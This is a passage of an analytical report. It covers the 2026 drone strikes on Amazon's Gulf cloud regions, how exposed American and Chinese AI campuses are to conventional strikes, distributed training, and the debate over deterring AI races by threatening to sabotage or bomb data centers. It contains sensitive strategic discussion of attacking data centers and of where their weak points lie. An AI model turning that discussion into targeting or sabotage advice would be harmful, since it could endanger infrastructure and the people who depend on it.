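The surviving zones also need enough spare capacity. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that Amazon can usually lose a single data center without much trouble, but that after losing several it may not have enough capacity left. If three zones each run at two-thirds of capacity and one fails, the other two can carry the whole load by running at full capacity. If two fail, the third can carry only half of the load.

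Standard recovery plans failed in both the UAE and Bahrain because Amazon lost a second zone before it could repair the first. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* attributes the failure to the "simultaneous" loss of two UAE zones, which is a little misleading because Amazon reported those losses about 18 hours apart. In Bahrain, Amazon lost one zone on 2 March and another in April, at least 30 days later.

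Long repairs therefore weaken the design even if nobody attacks again. For a region with two zones left:

chance of another failure during repairs ≈ 2 × failures per zone per year × repair time in years

Suppose each zone has a serious accident once every five years. If repairs take six hours, the chance of another failure in that time is:

2 × 0.2 × (6 ÷ 8,760) ≈ 0.03%

If repairs take six months, it is:

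2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 20%

The accident rate is illustrative, but the ratio between the two results depends only on the repair time. The failure rate also rises during a war.

Customers who spread their data across zones also still need a backup in another region. TeleGeography notes that customers are responsible for their own remote backups. Some may have avoided them because of data residency rules, which require certain data to stay in a particular country. Amazon told customers to consider these rules when choosing a new region, but a bank required to keep its records in the UAE could not simply copy them to Europe.

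### Recovery and permanent losses

Amazon's forecasts for Bahrain became much more pessimistic over time, as the table shows. The entries for early March come from Pingoru's log. Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers* gives the date of the 30 April update, and Markovic (2026) reports the September update in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

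| Date | What Amazon told customers in Bahrain |
|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:03 UTC | Recovery would take "many hours" |
| 2 March, 14:23 UTC | Recovery would take at least a day |
| 3 March, 00:22 UTC | Recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage |
| 30 April | Restoring normal operations would take several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in Bahrain was beyond recovery, with another update due in early 2027 |

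The early forecasts suggest that even the owner of a damaged data center may need days to learn how bad the damage is. A tracking service can also mislead outsiders. Pingoru, for example, marks the Bahrain incident as "resolved" on 21 April, although the region was still unavailable.

In the UAE, Amazon restored some functions with software before it could repair the buildings. By early March, customers could store and retrieve new files in S3, but could not reliably retrieve files from before the attack. On 15 September, Amazon said that data held only in zone 2 was lost. It was still trying to recover resources in zone 3 and also in zone 1, which had been working normally in early March. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* still listed both regions as having a major outage on 18 November, more than eight months after the strikes.

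Most customers moved to other regions. Those in Bahrain had about a month to do so, because Amazon began advising them to leave after it lost the first zone, and the rest of the region kept working until April. Customers with data only in zone 2 of the UAE region had no such warning.

Red Hat, a software company that runs a service on AWS, told customers at 13:37 UTC on 2 March to move their work to another zone, according to its *AWS Outage* (2026). At 17:52 it told them instead to restore their backups in another region, ideally in Europe.

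Amazon waived all usage charges in the two regions for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million. It later suspended some billing there while it worked on repairs.

### Attacks and threats in April

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps then named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", including Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and G42, according to W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026).

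On 2 April Iran claimed to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai. The Dubai government's media office called this "fake news", but said a day later that debris from an intercepted weapon had fallen on the front of an Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, a business district. Neither statement establishes that Iran hit a data center, but the debris shows that an intercepted weapon can still cause some damage on the ground.

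Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's facility on 1 April, which it blamed on Iranian aggression. It reported another fire at a facility on 5 April, and did not name the owner in either case. Amazon lost its second Bahrain zone that month, and either fire could be connected to the loss, but Amazon has not given an exact date or cause.

In a video on 3 April, Iranian spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened to attack Stargate UAE if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants. He also threatened energy and communications infrastructure belonging to Israel and to companies in the region with American shareholders. eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* says this was the first time Iran had named a particular facility. That may be wrong, since Small Wars Journal cites a March analysis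 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that Iran had a target list of 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE.

Iran had not attacked the Stargate site by 6 April, according to OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026). A ceasefire was in place by 9 April, and G42 has since finished the campus's first two buildings.

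### Whether Iran chose the data centers deliberately

Iran's semi-official Fars news agency said the attack in Bahrain was deliberate and aimed "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. The Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked because AWS hosts work for the US military. Amazon declined to comment on the claim.

The US military uses AWS. Kahn reports that the Pentagon's cloud programme relies on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. News organizations also reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and to identify targets in the war. It is not known whether any of this work ran in the Gulf data centers. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the more sensitive government work stays in facilities in the United States, though some contractor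 and non-operational data may have been affected.

Iran had a reason to claim the strikes whether or not it had planned them, because hitting a company that serves the US military looks better than missing another target, such as an airport. Gulf cities also suffered collateral damage and hits from stray weapons in those days, according to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026). In Bahrain, where Iran's claim is most specific, the drone hit something near the data center rather than the building itself. It may have missed, or Iran may have been aiming at something else.

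The UAE strikes are better evidence of intent. Amazon keeps its zones apart, so stray drones would be unlikely to hit data centers in two of them directly. The later threats against technology companies also fit a deliberate campaign, although Iran could have adopted the idea after seeing how much attention the first strikes received. Iran probably chose at least the UAE sites on purpose, but there is no public evidence of its targeting orders.

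### When a commercial data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict protects civilian property but lets armed forces attack military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Iran and the United States have not ratified the treaty, but the definition is widely regarded as customary law that binds every country.

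A commercial data center can meet these conditions if armed forces use it to plan operations or process intelligence, even if it also serves other customers. The conditions apply to each building separately, so Amazon's military contracts would not make an AWS site in Bahrain a lawful target if that site handled only shopping and banking. Having American shareholders, which Zolfaghari mentioned in his threat, is not a legal ground for an attack.

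Governments and lawyers disagree about how directly a target must contribute to military action. The US Defense Department's law of war manual includes some economic targets that help an enemy sustain a war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many legal scholars reject this broad view, because almost any large business supports a country's war effort through taxes. The manual's position would also make it easier for America's enemies to justify attacks on cloud companies.

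An attacker must also do everything feasible to check what a target is before striking. Taken literally, Fars's statement means that Iran attacked to find out what the Bahrain site did, which would be hard to reconcile with this duty. But the translation could be loose, and the original could have meant that Iran wanted to expose the site's role.

Even a strike on a military objective is unlawful if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property clearly count. A day without mobile banking probably counts for little by itself, but a hospital's loss of access to patient records could count for more. The ICRC argues that attackers must consider such indirect effects when they are foreseeable. These effects are difficult to assess for a data center, because an outsider usually doesn't know who its customers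 are.

The permanent loss of data in Bahrain and the UAE also raises the disputed question of whether data counts as property. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records a majority view that data is not an "object" under the existing rules. On that view, destroying a company's only copy of its records would not in itself count as damage to a civilian object, although destroying the server would. Critics object that losing the records can be far worse than losing the server.

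Governments that put military work in commercial data centers have duties as well. The 1977 treaty calls on them to keep military objectives away from civilians and civilian property as far as feasible. Separate data centers for military work would make the distinction between military and civilian property clearer, but armed forces would lose the spare capacity and lower prices that attract them to commercial clouds.

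Iran's strikes also raise the question of whether it could lawfully use force in the UAE and Bahrain at all, whatever the target. The answer depends mainly on the right of self-defence and on what part the two countries played in the attack on Iran.

### How far the case applies to AI campuses

The strikes show that conventional weapons can put a modern data center out of service for months, even without a direct hit. The time needed for repairs alone is less clear, because the long outage reflects the danger of further attacks as well as the damage. Amazon has little reason to install new servers where another drone might destroy them. A company might rebuild faster in a country at peace.

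These were ordinary cloud sites, and Amazon's posts about the damage do not mention AI chips. They were also a small part of its business. AWS had revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, or about $14.1 billion a month. If the charges waived for March were typical, the two regions brought in about:

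$0.15 billion ÷ $14.1 billion ≈ 1% of AWS's revenue

The data centers in the six Gulf Cooperation Council countries had a combined capacity of 2.0 GW in March, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, one of the largest AI campuses, has about half that capacity by itself.

An attack on an AI campus would also cause a different kind of loss, mainly of computing capacity rather than training progress. Developers regularly save the state of a training run and can copy it to another site in well under an hour over a fast link, so with a recent copy elsewhere they would lose little progress. To continue at the same speed, though, they would need an equal amount of idle compute, which is much harder to find than space for a bank's database. Justin Copie, head of the AWS partner Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people underestimate how scarce AI computing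 capacity is.

The strikes are also weak evidence of whether Iran could attack a campus in Texas, because Bahrain and the UAE are just across the Gulf from Iran, while Abilene is more than 11,000 km away. But they are directly relevant to Stargate UAE, which Iran has already threatened and could reach with the same kinds of drones.

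## How distance, defences and dispersal affect exposure to conventional strike

The big American and Chinese campuses are much farther from a likely attacker than Amazon's data centers in the Gulf are from Iran, though by very different amounts.

The table gives the shortest distances over the earth's surface from the centre of the city nearest each site. The distances are approximate, rounded to 50 km, or to 500 km between American cities and China. "Coast" includes sea bays but not the Great Lakes. The table is based on the assumption that the likely adversary is China for the American sites, the United States for the Chinese sites and Iran for the Gulf sites. For the Chinese sites, the last column gives the distance to Seoul because South Korea is the nearest country with large American bases.

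| Nearest city | Site | Coast | Land border | Likely adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Stargate | 500 km | 350 km (Mexico) | 9,500 km |
| Memphis | Colossus 1 and 2 | 550 km | 950 km (Canada) | 9,500 km |
| South Bend | New Carlisle | 850 km | 250 km (Canada) | 9,000 km |
| Columbus | Prometheus | 550 km | 200 km (Canada) | 9,500 km |
| Atlanta | Fairwater Atlanta | 400 km | 900 km (Canada) | 10,000 km |
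| Wuhu | Huawei and others | 250 km | 1,100 km (North Korea) | 1,050 km |
| Ulanqab | VNET and others | 450 km | 300 km (Mongolia) | 1,250 km |
| Hohhot | Huawei Horinger | 550 km | 250 km (Mongolia) | 1,350 km |
| Qingyang | Gansu hub | 950 km | 700 km (Mongolia) | 1,750 km |
| Zhongwei | Ningxia hub | 1,100 km | 450 km (Mongolia) | 1,900 km |
| Abu Dhabi | Stargate UAE | On the coast | 150 km (Oman) | 250 km |
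| Manama | Amazon's Bahrain region | On the coast | None (island) | 200 km |

Memphis and Hohhot are about equally far from the sea, but American forces are based within 1,400 km of Hohhot, while the United States has no powerful rival nearby.

### What distance protects against

Distance rules out the cheapest weapons. Small drones and short-range missiles can cross the Gulf but not the Pacific, so a distant attacker needs long-range missiles, bombers or submarines. These are expensive and limited in number, and in a war the attacker would also want them to strike ports, airfields and command posts.

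Distance also gives the defender more time. At 900 km/h, an aircraft or cruise missile takes 37 minutes to fly 550 km and 17 minutes to fly 250 km. A data center can't move, so the extra minutes mainly help people take shelter and air defences respond. An attacker flying far inland may also have to pass several groups of radars, fighters and missile batteries, each with a chance to stop it. Ballistic missiles are much faster and leave only a few minutes at these distances.

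Submarines and ships can carry missiles close to a coast, so a site's distance from the sea may matter more than its distance from enemy territory. Bombers can reach distant targets by refuelling in the air. In June 2025, American bombers flew about 11,000 km from Missouri to strike nuclear sites in Iran.

Distance gives no protection from attackers who are already inside the country. In June 2025, Ukraine launched small drones from trucks near several Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Guards and local police are more useful against this kind of attack than coastal radars.

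### Whether the American interior is safe

The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), says China's military buildup has made the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable". One new detail is a conventionally armed missile with intercontinental range. It can reach Alaska, Hawaii and part of the continental United States, according to Erickson's *Key Pentagon China Military Power Report Reveal* (2025). The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report* identifies that part as the northwest and quotes Erickson as saying that China is the first country publicly assessed to have such a weapon in service.

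Cruise missiles fly through the atmosphere like aircraft. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Golden Dome for America* (2025), a chart of missile threats, shows China beginning to field cruise missiles that could strike Alaska, Hawaii and the West Coast. Russia can already strike large parts of the United States with cruise missiles launched from aircraft, ships, submarines and land. The agency expects China and Russia to have about 5,000 each by 2035, up from roughly 1,000 or fewer now. These missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and the totals don't show how many could get within range of the United States.

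None of the five largest American campuses is in the places that these assessments say Chinese conventional missiles could reach. The US interior is therefore well protected from those missiles for now, but less so from Russian ones. Being inland protects much less against sabotage.

The official assessments deserve some caution. The Defense Intelligence Agency made its chart to show what Golden Dome, a proposed missile defence system, would defend against, according to its *DIA releases 'Golden Dome' missile threat assessment* (2025). The chart therefore describes what rivals could do rather than what they are likely to do. The Pentagon says that China's military is currently focused on the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula. China could not use missiles it fired at Tennessee or Texas in a war over Taiwan.

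### Whether western China is beyond reach

Much of China's new AI compute is no deeper inland than Memphis. Sites in western China differ widely in their distance from the sea, which people who call the region unreachable tend to overlook. Zhongwei is about twice as far from the sea as Hohhot and two and a half times as far as Ulanqab. Companies are building most of the new capacity in Inner Mongolia, where Hohhot and Ulanqab are, partly because it is close to Beijing. Huawei's Wuhu campus is in the east, only 250 km from the coast.

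Bombers that can refuel in the air can reach even Zhongwei, but they would have to cross a lot of defended airspace, which makes an attack riskier and limits how often the attacker could repeat it.

These sites are less exposed than their short distance from Seoul suggests. Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 km) from China, according to the Pentagon. That range covers all of South Korea and Japan, so the United States might be unable to use its nearest bases freely and would then have to rely more on forces from farther away. South Korea and Japan could also refuse to let the United States attack the Chinese mainland from their territory.

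Distance to a border matters only if the neighbouring country is hostile or can't control its own territory. Hohhot is only 250 km from the Mongolian border, but Mongolia is landlocked between China and Russia and seems unlikely to let American forces in. The same condition applies to the US borders with Canada and Mexico.

China's remote western hubs are harder to attack than Inner Mongolia, but all are within reach. American forces have more practice than Chinese forces at attacking distant targets and start from closer bases, so China's inland campuses are probably more exposed than America's.

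### Air defences and hardening

The United States has less air defence at home than its military budget might suggest. Its current systems were "built for limited, largely ballistic threats", according to *Why Golden Dome for America*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). That means a few long-range missiles from a country such as North Korea. American forces use most of their other air defences to protect troops and bases overseas, "almost to the exclusion of the homeland", a speaker said at CSIS's *“Homeland Cruise Missile Defense” Panel 1*. A cruise missile that reached the American coast might therefore meet few further defences on its way inland.

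One answer is to put air defences beside the data centers themselves, as the UAE is reportedly planning to do. The cost is not absurd. A battery of Patriot missiles, one of the main American air defence systems, costs roughly $1 billion with its interceptors. For a campus with 1 GW of IT power, worth $38 billion, that is:

$1 billion ÷ $38 billion ≈ 2.6%

The supply of interceptors is a bigger problem than their price, because manufacturers make only a limited number and cities, airfields and power stations need them too. Each battery protects only a limited area, so one large campus is much cheaper to defend than twenty small sites in different states. Debris from an intercepted weapon can still fall on a building, as happened in Dubai in April.

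Operators can also harden a site with blast-resistant concrete or put it underground. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat for this to be easy. That seems right for a gigawatt campus, which would still need power and cooling from the surface. The argument is weaker for a small facility, which may be why Emirati officials are considering storing their most sensitive data inside mountains but not putting the whole of Stargate UAE there.

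### Spreading a training run over several sites

Developers can also depend less on any one campus by training a single model across several. Google did this with Gemini Ultra. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater campuses in Georgia and Wisconsin with its own fibre network to do the same, and Chinese telecom companies have tested similar links between cities.

The usual method gives each site a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data. After each step, the sites exchange the changes they want to make to the model and average them. Atlanta and the Wisconsin campus are about 1,000 km apart, so a signal takes only about 10 milliseconds to go there and back. The difficulty is the amount of data. If a model has a trillion parameters and each change takes two bytes, a site has to send two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second this takes:

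16 trillion bits ÷ 100 billion bits per second = 160 seconds

Suppose the chips need 10 seconds to compute each step and then wait for the exchange to finish. The share of time they spend waiting is:

waiting time ÷ (waiting time + computing time) = 160 ÷ 170 ≈ 94%

Almost all of the chips' time would be wasted. There are two ways round this:

| Approach | Waiting time | Computing time between exchanges | Share of time lost |
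|---|---|---|---|
| 100-gigabit link, exchange after every step | 160 s | 10 s | 94% |
| Link 100 times as fast, exchange after every step | 1.6 s | 10 s | 14% |
| 100-gigabit link, exchange after every 500 steps | 160 s | 5,000 s | 3% |

Real systems can do better by sending data while the chips compute. Microsoft is paying for faster links. The other approach needs far less bandwidth, but the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the developer may need more computing to get an equally good model. With either approach, the slowest site can delay the others, which is a particular problem in China, where many data centers have different, incompatible chips.

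Dispersal makes a developer less exposed to any one attack. A developer that trains on four equal sites and loses one keeps three-quarters of its compute and several copies of the model. The attacker has to reach more places, and the defender has more time to react after the first attack. But the sites have to be far enough apart. Amazon's zones were far enough apart to protect against a fire, but not against a war. The UAE's plan to spread its campus around the country has the same weakness, because all of the UAE is within 500 km of the Iranian mainland.

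Dispersal doesn't help much against a cyberattack, because linked sites run the same software. It also doesn't help if the sites depend on one power grid.

Dispersal can make compute harder to detect only if each site is small. Microsoft's linked campuses are as easy to find as any others of their size. To escape notice, a developer would need sites of around 10 MW or less, and it would take about 125 of them to match Colossus 2. Each would need a building, a power supply, fast fibre and staff. A foreign intelligence agency would be less likely to spot any particular site, but it would have about 125 chances to find one and might then be able to trace the fibre to the others.

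Dispersing compute could get easier. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect better chips, algorithms and distributed training to eventually make very large data centers unnecessary for work beyond today's frontier. They don't give a date, and the largest developers are still building bigger campuses.

### The argument that vulnerability could keep the peace

Exposure is a problem for a site's owner to reduce, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that it could also prevent a dangerous AI race. They call this idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War principle that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

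The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. A country that had it alone might develop weapons nobody else could match and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use it peacefully, so they would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Expecting this, the country would have less reason to race ahead.

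The rivals' options range from spying and covert sabotage, through open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centers. Under MAIM a country acts first, and Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that this is not retaliation. The threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, whereas mutual assured destruction requires a country to survive a nuclear strike and hit back at the right enemy.

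Exposed data centers help make the threat believable. Frontier projects need hardware worth billions of dollars in buildings that are hard to hide or bury. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have weak security and that the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile, so MAIM doesn't depend only on missiles.

The idea of attacking data centers to prevent superintelligence slightly predates MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* recounts that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on frontier AI development and said participating countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky wanted to enforce an agreement, whereas MAIM could operate without one.

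### Whether either side could carry out the threat

Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND doubts that the physical part of the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

The five largest American campuses probably have about 18% of the country's AI compute, so losing all of them would leave more than four-fifths. Interrupting a single developer's training run would be easier. But as Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the developer could continue elsewhere if its government or a cloud company gave it other customers' chips, and it could eventually rebuild. The first two buildings at Abilene, built on open land, took about 18 months to get running, so conventional attacks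 could cause a serious delay but probably not a permanent stop.

The two countries are also vulnerable in different ways. Permits and company announcements describe the American campuses, but China would have trouble reaching them with conventional weapons. The United States has bases much closer to China, but public estimates place only about a tenth of China's AI compute in particular buildings. Unless intelligence agencies know much more, which they may, the United States could reach many Chinese data centers without being sure which ones were important for AI.

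### The danger of escalation

An attack on the territory of a nuclear power could lead to nuclear war. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China doesn't seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. The Pentagon has since described a conventional Chinese missile, but American officers watching a launch would still have to guess what the warhead was.

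Cyberattacks are less likely to cause such a mistake, but they still carry risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If AI companies improve their security enough to block cyberattacks and covert sabotage, a rival that still wants to stop a project will have only missiles left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this situation dangerously unstable.

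Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect frightened governments to consider sabotage anyway, and think agreed steps of escalation would let them signal alarm more safely than a sudden attack would. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares MAIM with a peaceful world, but a weaker one to proposals that would also slow the race. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high both under mutual threats of sabotage and if the US government races for superintelligence. They rate it as low under an internationally agreed halt, which is their preferred option but hard to achieve.

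### Where the line would be

AI development is gradual, so it gives a rival a less clear trigger for a response than a nuclear explosion, which nobody can mistake for ordinary activity. The compute of the world's largest site has doubled about every seven months since 2024 through a series of new buildings and chip deliveries, and it is hard to say which of them should have alarmed a rival. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a country could keep taking small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack.

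Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large number of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human help. They think it would take months or years to produce superintelligence from there, leaving time to react. They also argue that a line needn't be exact. No country has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said precisely how it would respond.

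Satellite images can't show whether anyone has crossed this line, so a rival would need spies, stolen data or inspections to find out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or it might miss a real breakthrough because the important change was in the algorithms. The essay's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because DeepSeek had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors.

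Hidden and dispersed compute would make both mistakes more likely. Barnett and Scher think a balance of sabotage threats stays stable only if countries can see a lot of each other's projects and can easily disrupt them. They believe both conditions probably hold today, when frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that they may not last. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous and want to supplement spying with chip location checks and inspections. These measures require rivals to cooperate, which is hardest when they most fear each other.

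### Whether leaders would act

A government that understood all this might still wait, because it hoped to copy or steal the rival's model or doubted that superintelligence was close. Training a model is a normal business activity, and bombing a data center in a country that the attacker is not at war with would be well outside the usual behaviour of states. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so leaders would never face a single moment when they must attack or lose.

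Hendrycks and Khoja think norms can change quickly, as they did for nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands could begin without a new doctrine, because they already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Their argument is convincing for the lower steps of the escalation ladder, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a president would approve a missile strike.

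Iran's attacks on Amazon's cloud sites are the only real precedent for a strike on data centers. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites them as evidence that data centers have already become strategic targets. But Iran was already at war, and neither Iran nor the countries where it hit the sites have nuclear weapons. The attacks show that a government will strike data centers during a war, which is very different from one nuclear power attacking another's data centers to prevent a future technology.

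Delaney tries to put numbers on the whole argument, with China as the country making the threats. The estimates are 70% that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, 60% that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and 60% that the United States would then back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are personal judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Lowering each by ten percentage points would give 15%, and raising each by ten points would give 39%. The 60% for Chinese action also covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks the more violent options are much less likely, so the chance that conventional strikes on data centers would play a part must be well below 25%.

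Even a credible threat to destroy a country's AI project might not persuade it to stop. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try. This argument leaves out the risk of a wider war, which a country avoids by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined country, because that country has to spend money and time on protection instead of research.

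### Opposite advice about protecting data centers

Supporters and critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would give the owner of a large campus conflicting advice. Supporters want data centers to stay visible and vulnerable, and to be far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Supporters would therefore prefer a campus like Abilene or Hyperion to a bunker.

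Mazarr recommends nearly the reverse: dispersing AI infrastructure, concealing parts of it, hardening it and defending it, so that nobody believes a first strike would succeed. He also proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive a crisis, whoever is ahead in the AI race.

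Mazarr's case for resilience is stronger than the case for deliberately leaving data centers exposed, because dispersal and air defence also protect against accidents, terrorists and countries like Iran that have no part in a superintelligence race. Concealment is the weak point in the plan, because China might respond by hiding its own sites. That would make it harder for the United States to learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, which Mazarr also wants. The United States could avoid setting that example by dispersing and defending its data centers openly, although a suspicious rival might still wonder why it was taking such precautions.
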